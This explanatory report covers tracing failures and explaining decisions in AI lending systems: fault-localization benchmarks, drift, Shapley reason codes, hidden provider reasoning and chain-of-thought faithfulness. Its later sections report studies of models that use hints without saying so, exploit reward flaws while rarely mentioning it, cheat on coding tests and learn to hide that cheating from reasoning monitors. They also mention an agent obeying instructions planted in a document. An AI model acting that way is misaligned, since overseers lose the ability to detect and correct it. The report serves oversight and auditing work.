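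How a product uses a model can matter as much as the choice of model. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three 2026 models on all of Who&When. When the models read the whole log at once, they found the exact step at fault in 15% to 18% of runs. DeFA first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. With this method, the same models found it in 49% to 53% of runs. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of films, a second agent overlooked one of them, and a later step reported the wrong count. DeFA traced the failure to the second agent's misreading.

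The large TRAIL gains from the Deepchecks framework, which scores spans separately, are harder to interpret. Madvil and colleagues, who work for the vendor, define accuracy as the share of reported errors that match a label. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) defines it as the share of labelled errors that the judge finds. If a run contains six labelled errors and the judge reports only one error, correctly, it scores 100% by the first definition and 17% by the second. The framework could therefore have missed many errors despite its scores of 62% and 64%. Madvil and colleagues also found inconsistent labels in TRAIL. For the same malformed request, annotators sometimes blamed the model call that wrote it and sometimes the tool call that failed.

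Models find a much larger share of errors in benchmarks where the errors were planted. To build Who&When Pro, according to *ReCast* (2026), researchers inserted one error into each successful run and kept the runs that then failed. When Deng and colleagues had models read each log in one go, the models found 68% to 72% of these errors, compared with 15% to 18% in the original benchmark. The models and method were the same, so the difference must come from the data. Planted errors may stand out more, and their labels are more reliable.

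Other 2026 tests suggest that errors in long, natural runs remain hard to locate. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) accepted answers on the labelled step or up to three steps before it, but seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, still averaged only 40% to 44% accuracy across seven sets of runs. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, GPT-5.4 identified the first error in 15% of runs.

Better use of models' internal data might help locate faults. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of seven small open models. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on short runs, the classifier found the faulty step 48% of the time, compared with 14% for the best prompt. They conclude that the model's activations contain more information about the fault than its answers do. But the classifier was trained on labelled runs, which the prompting method didn't use, and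 this may explain part of the gap. A lender can't use this method on a commercial model whose activations the provider keeps private.

### What the log has to contain

All these methods depend on what was recorded. Who&When mostly preserves what the agents wrote and leaves out what they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that such logs aren't enough to reliably trace at least 21% of the failures in Who&When to a step. They collected 220 failed runs with full inputs and system details. Their best method that worked from the record alone found the exact step in 30% of runs, but this fell to 17% when they removed the inputs and system details. A lender that records only its agent's outputs would have the same difficulty tracing failures.

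Allowing the method to rerun parts of the system raised accuracy from 30% to 33%. When the method had only the record and did not know the correct final answer, accuracy fell from 30% to 26%. The lender will often lack that answer too, because it may never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. These benchmarks also consist almost entirely of runs with known faults, whereas the operator of a live system has to find the bad runs first.

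The answer can also depend on how the benchmark defines blame. Suppose the loan agent misreads the income and a checking agent fails to notice. Zhang and colleagues' definition makes the misreading the decisive error because it came first. Chen and colleagues would choose the failed check because the run could still have recovered until then. Applying their rule to people as well could move the blame from the software to the credit officer who accepted its recommendation.

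### From the faulty step to its cause

In the loan example, the faulty step is the final model call, where 3,200 became 2,300. An engineer now knows where the error occurred, but not why. The employer's letter may have given 2,300 as base pay, the statement's layout may have placed another payment beside the word "income", or the model may occasionally misread figures in any long input. The trace could fit all three explanations, and each would need a different repair.

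To find out what led the model to get the step wrong, the engineer has to change the suspected cause, for example by removing the letter, and run the step again. The definition of a decisive error doesn't identify that cause, because it concerns only what would have happened after the step if the model had got it right.

Models that locate faults well may not explain them well. In *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of coding agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of five models at finding the faulty step, with 56% accuracy, but only 46% of its explanations were accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second at finding the step but gave the most accurate explanations, at 53%. Even an accurate explanation may only describe the mistake. "The agent used the wrong income" is true of the loan, but it doesn't identify what in the input, if anything, led the model to write 2,300.

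## Explaining the score of a predictive model

The loan file also contains the scoring model's score of 18%, which is easier to explain than the agent's misread income. Because the model has a fixed list of inputs, a lender can change one, run the model again and compare the scores. Monitoring products use such comparisons to work out how much each input contributed to a score. They also check whether the mix of applicants and the scores they receive have changed since the lender built the model.

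### Drift

If the model predicts default within a year, the lender has to wait a year to know the outcome of every loan it made this month. According to Google Cloud, the true outcome in fraud detection and lending can lag by days, weeks or months. An employer can check a hiring model's prediction only after seeing the new employee's work, and it never sees the work of the people it rejected.

Results for approved applicants alone can mislead. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) simulated applicants whose true risk was known. An earlier lending policy had accepted 69% of them. Only 3.3% of those accepted would default, compared with 8.7% of all applicants.

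While they wait for outcomes, lenders look for drift, a change in a model's inputs, outputs or accuracy compared with a reference period. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The lender sorts applicants into bands and compares each band's share in the reference period, *e*, with its share now, *a*:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

| Score band | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
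|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

The common rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 is stable does not account for the number of applicants. Even if the underlying shares had not changed, a sample of 50 applicants would give a PSI of 0.063 or more about one time in five, while a sample of 1,000 would almost never do so. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore turns the index into a statistical test. It also warns that one small band can dominate the total. A band that shrinks from 2% of applicants to 0.1% adds 0.057, almost as much as the whole shift in the table.

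A model's predictions can become less accurate while its PSI stays stable. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the example of a model for collecting overdue debts, which can look stable while inflation or higher interest rates reduce people's ability to pay. Similarly, this year's loan applicants could have the same incomes and debts as last year's but default twice as often. Specialists call this concept drift, as opposed to data drift, which is a change in the inputs. The PSI can also rise without any loss of accuracy, for example when a lender starts advertising to younger customers.

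Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor, which Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021) introduced, covers both kinds of drift. It also tracks bias and attribution, which is the share of a score that the software assigns to each input. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* describes reports on these shares and the alerts sent when they cross a threshold. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* describes a similar service.

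As long as the model and the comparison data stay the same, the shares can change only if the inputs change. Attribution drift therefore gives the lender no new evidence about accuracy, but it helps show which input changes matter. If an input barely affects the score, the lender can investigate its drift later. Arize's *How to Interpret SHAP* recommends sorting drifting inputs by importance in this way. AWS closed Amazon's product to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features for it.

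### The Shapley value

Explaining one applicant's score requires a way to divide it among the model's inputs. Many tools, including the one described in AWS's *Feature Attributions that Use Shapley Values*, use a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. In a scoring model, the inputs are the players, and the gain is the difference between the applicant's score and a comparison score.

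The calculation starts with comparison values for every input and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that input switches, taken over every possible order:

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

Here K is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes k. The model returns the score v(S) when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have comparison values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S switch before k.

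Suppose the lender's model has two inputs, debt ratio and length of employment, and the comparison values are typical of all applicants. The model returns 8% when both inputs are set to the comparison values, 12% with only the applicant's debt ratio, 11% with only the applicant's short employment, and 18% with both of the applicant's values.

| Order | Added by debt ratio | Added by short employment |
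|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio first | 12 − 8 = 4 points | 18 − 12 = 6 points |
| Employment first | 18 − 11 = 7 points | 11 − 8 = 3 points |
| Average | 5.5 points | 4.5 points |

The shares add up to the 10 points between 8% and 18%. The two inputs add 4 and 3 points on their own, so the other 3 points arise only when both inputs occur together. The method splits those 3 points equally.

An input's share differs from the effect of changing that input. If this applicant had a typical debt ratio and the same short employment, the score would fall from 18% to 11%, a drop of 7 points, while the debt ratio's share is 5.5 points.

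Two inputs require four scores, three require eight, and 20 require more than a million. For models with many inputs, software therefore estimates the shares or combines related inputs into groups.

### Choosing the comparison group

The lender could instead compare the applicant with people it narrowly approved. Suppose their debts were nearly as high, but they had been in their jobs longer. The model now returns 14% with neither of the applicant's values, 15% with the debt ratio alone, 17% with the short employment alone and, as before, 18% with both. The debt ratio's share falls to 1 point and short employment gets 3. The main reason has changed from debt to employment, although the applicant, the model and the score are the same.

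In a simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov compared each declined applicant with a random sample of people who had narrowly passed, then with the people who had narrowly passed whom the model treated most similarly to the applicant. The leading reason for the decline changed for 32% of declined applicants.

One of these applicants had a recent, seriously late payment and was using 53% of their available credit. Compared with the random sample, late payments accounted for more than the entire gap in scores, because some of the applicant's other inputs were better than the sample's. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, and compared with them, credit use accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. Their applicants were simulated, so the 32% isn't an estimate for real lenders.

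Errors in the model mattered much less. With the comparison applicants held fixed, the fitted model and the true risks gave the same leading reason for 93% of declined applicants.

### From shares to reason codes

US lenders that refuse an applicant generally have to give the main reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo, 2022) proposes choosing an approved applicant as a reference and dividing the difference between the two applicants' scores among the inputs. The lender can then take the few inputs with the largest shares and look up a standard phrase for each, called a reason code. In the loan case, the codes might read "debt too high relative to income" and "time in current employment too short".

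The official commentary on the US rule gives two examples of comparison groups: applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and all applicants. It does not require any single method. The loan example uses the same two groups, so the lender could plausibly put either reason first. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) favor a group near the approval standard. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application rather than approving it, and comparison with this group shows the applicant where they fell short. Nair and colleagues' method allows this choice, but their illustration used a much stronger applicant.

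Shanklin and colleagues also show how a notice based on a correct calculation can leave out the most useful reason. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 units of risk only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 units evenly between credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Correcting the credit use alone would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either of the listed problems. If the credit-use figure were a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

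Ranking inputs by the effect of changing each one alone can miss inputs that affect the score. If a model applies a single penalty when either of two problems is present, and both are present, fixing only one doesn't change the score, so neither would appear in the ranking.

Products don't always include explanations for individual applicants as standard. Arize, for example, tells customers to contact its support team if they need to look up the explanation for a single prediction. Even when the lender has an explanation, it covers only the score. In the loan case, the agent and the credit officer both handled the application after it was scored, and the officer could have refused it for another reason.

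### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the result, such as "approved if debt were lower". Two of the four scores in the first loan example provide such explanations. The applicant would score 11% with a typical debt ratio and 12% with a typical length of employment. Both are below the lender's 15% cut-off.

If the cut-off were 10%, the Shapley shares would still be 5.5 and 4.5 points, but neither change would be enough on its own. An applicant who knows only the shares can't tell these situations apart.

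Lowering the debt ratio to a typical value may be a bigger change than the applicant needs. To find the smallest sufficient change, the lender can lower the ratio step by step until the score reaches 15%. Nair and colleagues discuss using the nearest approvable point as the reference for attribution as well. They warn that the boundary between approval and refusal is an estimate, and that using a different reference for each applicant may be hard to explain to customers. They also suggest limiting the search to inputs that applicants can change more easily. For example, an applicant may be able to pay off a credit card this month, but can't gain two years of employment in that time.

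A counterfactual holds only for the model that produced it. If the lender retrains the model while the applicant is paying off the card, the same debt ratio may no longer be low enough. In this lender's process, a passing score wouldn't guarantee the loan, because the agent could still recommend refusal.

### Correlated inputs

Switching inputs one at a time can create applicants who couldn't exist. A credit card with a balance of 5,000 and a limit of 10,000 has a utilization of 50%. Replacing only the utilization with another applicant's 20% makes the three figures inconsistent. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by switching all three together. This gives a single share for card use as a whole, so the lender can't tell from it whether to name the balance, the limit or the utilization in its notice. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports grouping with a theoretical argument that attributions to individual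 inputs can fail even for very simple functions if one group of inputs is correlated.

Correlation between inputs also makes explanations depend on chance. If income and the debt ratio contain much of the same information, the model may rely mainly on income after one training run and mainly on the debt ratio after another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports that importance rankings were unstable under retraining in 68% of 77 public datasets. It also proves that no ranking can match each model, stay the same across retraining and put every correlated input in order. These results concern the importance of inputs across a whole model, so the 68% doesn't show how often the reasons given for one applicant's score would change.

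Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the attributions, which reduced reversals in the ranking to below 1%. Equally important inputs then tie. The average helps a lender study which inputs tend to matter. But if only one of those models scored the applicant, the average may give reasons that played no part in that model's score.

### Disagreement between models and methods

Two kinds of model can also reach the same answer in different ways. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models that gave the same yes-or-no answer, though their underlying scores could still differ. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, which covered 24 datasets, the two models' rankings of the inputs had a correlation below 0.5. The rankings mostly agreed when the models were of the same type, but often disagreed between tree-based and linear models.

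If two lending models combine income and debt differently, correct explanations of them should differ too, so this disagreement isn't necessarily an error. But the reasons listed for an applicant then depend partly on which type of model the lender happened to choose.

Explanation methods can disagree even when they are applied to the same model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier study of six methods, which found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people often treat as interchangeable. It argues, however, that many such comparisons are unfair because the methods calculate different quantities. Before treating a disagreement as a fault, a lender should check that both methods explain the same output and use the same comparison values. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement to how methods replace missing inputs and how they treat interactions,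 and it searches for groups of cases in which the explanations agree. These papers help a lender find the source of a disagreement, but the lender still has to choose which comparison it wants.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can tell from an input's share how the model would respond to a change in that input. Simpler models that use only the debt ratio show the difficulty. Suppose the comparison group has a ratio of 25%, the applicant has 45%, and the lender is considering three such models.

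| Model | Score at 25% debt | Score at 40% debt | Score at 45% debt | Debt ratio's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 8% | 15.5% | 18% | 10 points |
| Rises, then levels off | 8% | 18% | 18% | 10 points |
| Rises, then falls | 8% | 20% | 18% | 10 points |

The share is the same in all three models, yet reducing the debt ratio from 45% to 40% lowers the score in the first, leaves it unchanged in the second and raises it in the third.

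The theorem covers methods that are "complete" and "linear". In a complete method, the shares add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the comparison score. In a linear method, if the model simply adds up a separate effect for each input, each share depends only on that input's own effect. Standard Shapley methods have both properties. For sufficiently flexible models, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any test based only on these shares satisfies:

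specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The test distinguishes models that respond to a small change in one way, such as with a falling score, from models that respond in another, such as with a rising score. Sensitivity and specificity are the test's guaranteed success rates for the two kinds of model. No test based on the shares can guarantee a better result than random guessing.

The theorem describes the worst case, so it shows that misleading models exist but not that a particular lender has one. It doesn't apply to linear models, and lenders can restrict more complex ones. In their case study, Nair and colleagues constrained a neural network to be monotone, which can prevent a higher debt ratio from lowering the predicted risk. That would rule out the third model in the table, but not the second.

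Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks on eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They asked whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. In almost all the experiments, the Shapley method did little better than guessing. Simpler methods that use only small changes around the case sometimes did much better on tables of data. The experiments didn't include boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees and are the type of model in Sudjianto and Burakov's study.

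### Stating the comparison and testing the result

Supporters of attribution can accept much of this criticism. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that whoever wants the explanation should choose the comparison group deliberately, because the group determines which question the explanation answers. "Why 18% when applicants typically score 8%?" and "Why 18% when people who narrowly passed scored 14%?" can have different correct answers. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also considers this contrastive reading of Shapley values, although it is critical of them. On this view, an attribution is incomplete if the lender reports the shares but not the comparison group.

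Stating the group doesn't get around the theorem, because all three models in the debt-ratio table used the same group. The lender also has to test any conclusion about what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with different values. They calculate that about 20,000 runs could check whether a model responds to small changes in any of 10 inputs. The test would detect over 90% of the cases where it does and raise no false alarms. Their calculation assumes a limit on how abruptly the output can change.

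A question about one loan takes far fewer runs. The lender can score the applicant at debt ratios of 44%, 43%, 42% and so on, and see where the result changes. It can use attribution to choose which inputs to test first, and use the new scores to support what it tells the applicant.

Explanations can also be open to manipulation, since a company can choose whichever method or comparison group gives the most convenient reasons.

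### The score and the applicant's risk

Even a tested explanation of the score explains only the model. Sudjianto and Burakov separate an input's contribution to the score from the information it adds about actual default. Suppose that 10% of applicants who differ only in their card use will default, but 20% of those who use their cards as this applicant does will default. The odds of default, meaning the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, rise from 10/90 to 20/80, a factor of 2.25. That increase measures what the card information adds about risk, without comparing the applicant to anyone the lender approved.

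The two measures can differ a lot. Late payments, credit inquiries and card use may all be signs of the same financial trouble, so card use may add little information once the lender knows the rest of the record. In the simulation, card use contributed 0.42 on average to the gap in scores between declined applicants and those who narrowly passed. Once the rest of the record was known, it added only 0.19 of information about the risk of default. Both figures are in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of default. Sudjianto and Burakov could calculate the second figure because they had built the simulated population themselves. A real lender would have to estimate it, and their more accurate method relies on the lender's own model, so errors in that model can affect the estimate.

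Neither measure predicts what would happen if the applicant paid off some debt. Using savings to clear a credit card could lower the score while leaving less money for an emergency, so the real risk of default could rise or fall. The prediction may also be wrong. If the model overstates the applicant's risk, 5.5 and 4.5 points are still the correct shares of the score.

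## What a language model says about its own reasons

The agent's recommendation is harder to analyze than the scoring model's result, but it usually comes with explanations. A trace may show the model's reasoning text and citations linking the answer to documents.

In another version of the loan, the agent reads every figure correctly. The applicant earns 2,300 a month and repays 920, or 40% of income. The policy limit is 35%, but the policy allows exceptions for applicants with secure jobs. The employer's letter says that the applicant's contract ends in four months. The agent recommends refusal, citing the debt ratio but not the letter. A reviewer wants to know whether the agent would have recommended approval if the letter had described a permanent job.

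### What the providers return

An observability product can store only the reasoning text that the model's provider sends back. Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, Google's *Gemini thinking* and Microsoft's guide to OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud describe similar arrangements.

| Provider | Returned by default | Available on request |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, current Claude models | The answer, an empty field for the reasoning, and an encrypted copy of it | A summary |
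| OpenAI | The answer and the number of reasoning tokens | A summary, and an encrypted copy |
| Google, Gemini models | The answer and an encrypted form of the reasoning | A summary, which may be empty |
| Microsoft, OpenAI models on Azure | The answer and the number of reasoning tokens | A summary, not guaranteed for every request |

None of the four gives customers the full reasoning in readable form. The encrypted copy lets the provider restore the model's reasoning on the next call, but the lender can't read it. In a sample response OpenAI published, reasoning accounts for 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens. A product could record that number, and the lender would pay for those tokens, but neither would receive the reasoning text.

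OpenAI's page predates GPT-6, but Vercel, which sells an AI gateway, lists the same summary option in documentation that uses GPT-6 Astra as an example. A gateway can log only what the provider returns, so it doesn't help the lender here.

Anthropic uses a different model to write the summaries, so they are a further step away from the model that did the reasoning. On some Claude models, the summary setting also returns progress updates, which the agent writes between tool calls for the person watching it. The customer's software can't distinguish these from summaries of reasoning, so a trace viewer could display a progress update under the heading "reasoning".

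Companies use these terms loosely. Google Cloud's *Thinking*, for example, describes the display that customers see in Agent Studio first as the "full thinking process" and then as a summary.

Customers have little room to work around these limits. Microsoft warns that trying to extract the raw reasoning by other means may violate its acceptable use policy and lead to throttling or suspension. Anthropic says that asking several Claude models to include their internal reasoning in an answer may result in a refusal. The lender can still ask the agent to justify its recommendation, but that justification is written for a reader and may differ from the reasoning that came before it.

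According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna says he searched the logs of Anthropic's coding agent and found a 600-character signature with no text. He also writes that companies can get the full output through an enterprise agreement, but this is a personal blog post, so a lender should confirm the claim with Anthropic before relying on it.

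Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the main exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies that run its gpt-oss models can pass on the raw reasoning. A lender that needs the full text could run such a model itself, but it would have to check whether that model assesses applications as well as the commercial one does.

These limits weaken Jain and Agrawal's proposal to attach reasoning text to spans. With most commercial models, the lender would attach a summary of the reasoning, and only if it had requested one.

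### The hint experiments

Even with the full reasoning text, a reader would not know how faithful it is, meaning how well it identifies what actually caused the output. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested the faithfulness of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. For example, a model might answer B to the plain question, then switch to C when the researchers add a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. Since nothing else has changed, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers collected such cases, checked whether the reasoning text acknowledged using the hint, and corrected the result for answers that would have changed by chance.

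Some of the six kinds of hint were innocuous, like the professor's opinion. Others involved information the model arguably shouldn't have used, such as grading code that gave away the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Both models also acknowledged hints less often on the harder of the two question sets, which is a bad sign for relying on reasoning text in difficult cases.

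In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model in six environments where it could earn full reward by exploiting a flaw instead of solving the problem. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six environments, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Like a hint, the employer's letter is part of the model's input, and the model could use it without mentioning it. But the letter is legitimate evidence in a loan application, while the hints were shortcuts that researchers planted in exam questions. The lender therefore can't learn from the percentages how often its own agent fails to mention a document that affected its decision.

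Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments must have been a rationalization of an answer the model reached some other way. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on.

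So the same model could look almost perfectly faithful in one test and mostly unfaithful in another. The paired questions detect only rationalizations that lead to a contradiction. If a model's explanation leaves out a document that influenced its answer, but the model never contradicts itself, this test won't detect the omission.

### Why newer measurements disagree

*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the comparison on open-weight models and found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases, almost double Anthropic's figure. Different questions, differently worded hints or a looser definition of acknowledgement could each produce such a gap. "The model considered the professor's view" might count as an admission in one study but not in another.

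The difference matters a great deal to someone interpreting silence. Suppose the reviewer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the employer's letter decided the recommendation, then reads the full reasoning and finds no mention of it. If *a* is how often the model acknowledges a document that decided its answer, and *p* is the reviewer's starting probability, the new probability is:

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)]

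This assumes that the model never mentions the letter when the letter made no difference.

| Acknowledgement rate used | Chance that the letter decided it, after finding no mention |
|---|---|
| 25% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic) | 43% |
| 39% (DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic) | 38% |
| 74.8% (DeepSeek-R1, *Lie to Me*) | 20% |

At the lowest rate, the reviewer learns almost nothing about the letter from reading the reasoning. At the highest, the reasoning is useful evidence, but a one-in-five chance of being wrong is still high when the decision is to refuse a loan. None of these rates comes from loan applications, so the calculation mainly shows how much the reasoning's usefulness depends on a rate the lender doesn't have.

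Other researchers alter the reasoning itself instead of adding hints. *Lie to Me* describes earlier work in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer without the last half of its reasoning, it probably didn't need that half to reach the answer. For the loan, someone could change "40% of income" to "30% of income" in the middle of the reasoning and let the model finish. If it still recommended refusal, the stated ratio would seem less likely to be the cause. A customer can't do this with encrypted reasoning, and Anthropic requires customers who send reasoning back during tool use to leave it unmodified.

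Reasoning models seem to acknowledge hints more often than models that answer directly. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, although the comparison tested only hints that appealed to the user's opinion. The paper also cites evidence that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than its visible output. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this divergence between reasoning and answers in open-weight models. If it also occurs in commercial models, the answers customers receive are less informative than the reasoning behind them.

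Researchers outside AI companies can't easily repeat Anthropic's 2025 experiment on current Claude models. The experiment used a Claude model that returned its full reasoning to customers, while current models return a summary. If the summary didn't mention a hint the model had been given, an outside researcher couldn't tell whether the model or the summarizer had left it out.

### When reasoning text is informative

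Critics of the hint experiments object that the hints were too easy to use. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything down, so its written reasoning can leave out the professor without changing the answer. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of text, which rationalizes an answer, from text that the model needs to compute one.

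Von Arx, Deng and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested the objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. When they replaced the simple hints with clues that the models had to work through before using them, the models almost always showed that work in their reasoning.

The loan file contains both kinds of task. To find the monthly repayments, the agent may have to pick out payments to several creditors across three months of bank statements and add them up. If it can't do that without writing down intermediate totals, the full reasoning should be a good place to look for a mistake. The agent needs no such calculation to take account of a contract that ends in four months, so the letter the reviewer is asking about could change the recommendation without leaving any trace in the text.

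Even incomplete reasoning text can also help catch misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used a second model to monitor a coding agent for cheating, such as making a program exit early so its tests appeared to pass. The monitor caught 95% of this cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning, compared with 60% when it had only the agent's actions and outputs.

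OpenAI later ran 13 evaluations in 24 environments and concluded that monitoring reasoning is "far more effective than monitoring outputs alone". It has also found that models struggle to control what they write in their reasoning, which should make it harder for them to hide misconduct there. OpenAI monitors the reasoning of its internal coding agents. The company is assessing its own safety method, but its findings are consistent with METR's.

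Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well someone can detect or predict a model's behavior by reading its reasoning. It differs from faithfulness. A monitor that looks for cheating needs only one revealing sentence, which may appear even in reasoning that omits half of the model's reasons. Conversely, *Lie to Me* cites work showing that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if they omit important factors.

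Monitorability can also decline. Baker and colleagues found that when they penalized a model for reasoning about cheating, it could learn to keep cheating without stating the intention in its text. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6.

For a lender, reasoning text is more useful for flagging suspicious runs than for establishing the reasons for a particular refusal. If the security team reads in a summary that the agent is following instructions it found in the employer's letter, the team should investigate at once. But a summary with no mention of the letter doesn't rule out that the letter contained instructions or that the agent followed them. OpenAI's monitors have access to the full reasoning text, so their success rates may not apply to a monitor that reads only summaries.

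### What citations show

Citations seem more reliable because the reviewer can open the document and check them. In the loan case, the agent cites the bank statements for the income and repayments, and the lending policy for the 35% limit. All three figures appear in the cited documents, so the groundedness check described earlier would give this recommendation a 5.

That shows that the sources support the statements, but not that the model used them to reach its recommendation. A model can also use a source and still misstate it. When the agent misread an income of 3,200 as 2,300, it may have taken the number from the bank statement it cited. In that case, the citation pointed to the right document even though the figure was wrong.

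The opposite case is harder to notice. Suppose the model learned in training that lenders often set a debt limit of 35%, wrote that figure from memory, and then cited the lending policy because it happened to contain the same figure. The citation is correct, but the policy had no effect on what the model wrote. The problem would become visible only if the lender raised its limit to 40% and the model still wrote 35%.

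In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents for a model to answer from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between a citation's correctness, whether the document supports the statement, and its faithfulness, whether the model relied on the document. In an experiment designed to detect post-rationalization, in which a model cites a document it didn't rely on, up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness.

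The 57% is the highest rate in the study, which predates the models a lender would use in 2026. The study shows that correct citations can often be unfaithful, but it doesn't provide a rate for the loan agent. To get one, a lender would have to test its agent on its own documents.

Some models write citations as part of the answer. Other systems use a separate program to find a passage that matches each sentence after the answer is finished. Citations added afterward can help a credit officer check the facts, but they don't show what the model relied on, because the model didn't choose them. A trace viewer may display both kinds the same way, so the lender has to ask the vendor which kind the product uses.

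### The debt ratio and the employer's letter

Even perfectly faithful citations would cover only the statements the agent made. The agent wrote nothing about the employment contract, so there is no statement about it for an evaluator to check. The agent may have relied on the bank statements and the policy, as it said, but also refused to make an exception because of the letter, in which case its stated reason would be true but incomplete.

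The trace does show that the agent fetched the letter and, if the lender records prompts, that the model received it. Neither fact shows whether the letter affected the recommendation, because the agent fetches a letter for every applicant, including those it recommends approving.

If the reasoning summary said "The contract ends soon, which makes an exception hard to justify", that would be good evidence that the model had connected the letter to the decision, but the model might still have recommended refusal if the job had been permanent. If the summary doesn't mention the letter, the letter may have played no part, the model may have used it without writing about it, or the summarizer may have left out the mention.

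The answer matters to the applicant. Someone who learns only about the debt ratio may spend a year paying off a loan to get below 35%, when a new contract from the same employer would have been enough for an exception. To find out, the lender would have to rerun the case with a letter describing a permanent job and see whether the recommendation changes.

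## Testing what caused a recommendation

Replay means running a recorded case again. A lender can use replay as an experiment by changing one part of the recorded input, such as a letter, and keeping the rest the same. The lender runs each version many times, because the agent's answers vary, and compares the results.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) argues that observability and evaluation tools don't test what caused a recommendation. Shah is promoting an open-source tool for this purpose, but the argument doesn't depend on the tool.

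### The loan with and without the letter

Suppose the lender replays the case 20 times with the letter and 20 times without it.

| Version | Refuse | Approve | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the letter | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| Without the letter | 7 | 13 | 35% |

The difference is 55 percentage points. Its standard error is:

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 20) = 0.126

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of roughly 30 to 80 points. Newcombe's method, which suits small samples better, gives about 25 to 73. Both intervals are well above zero, but they are too wide to estimate the size of the effect precisely. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either side of the estimate would take about 120 runs of each version.

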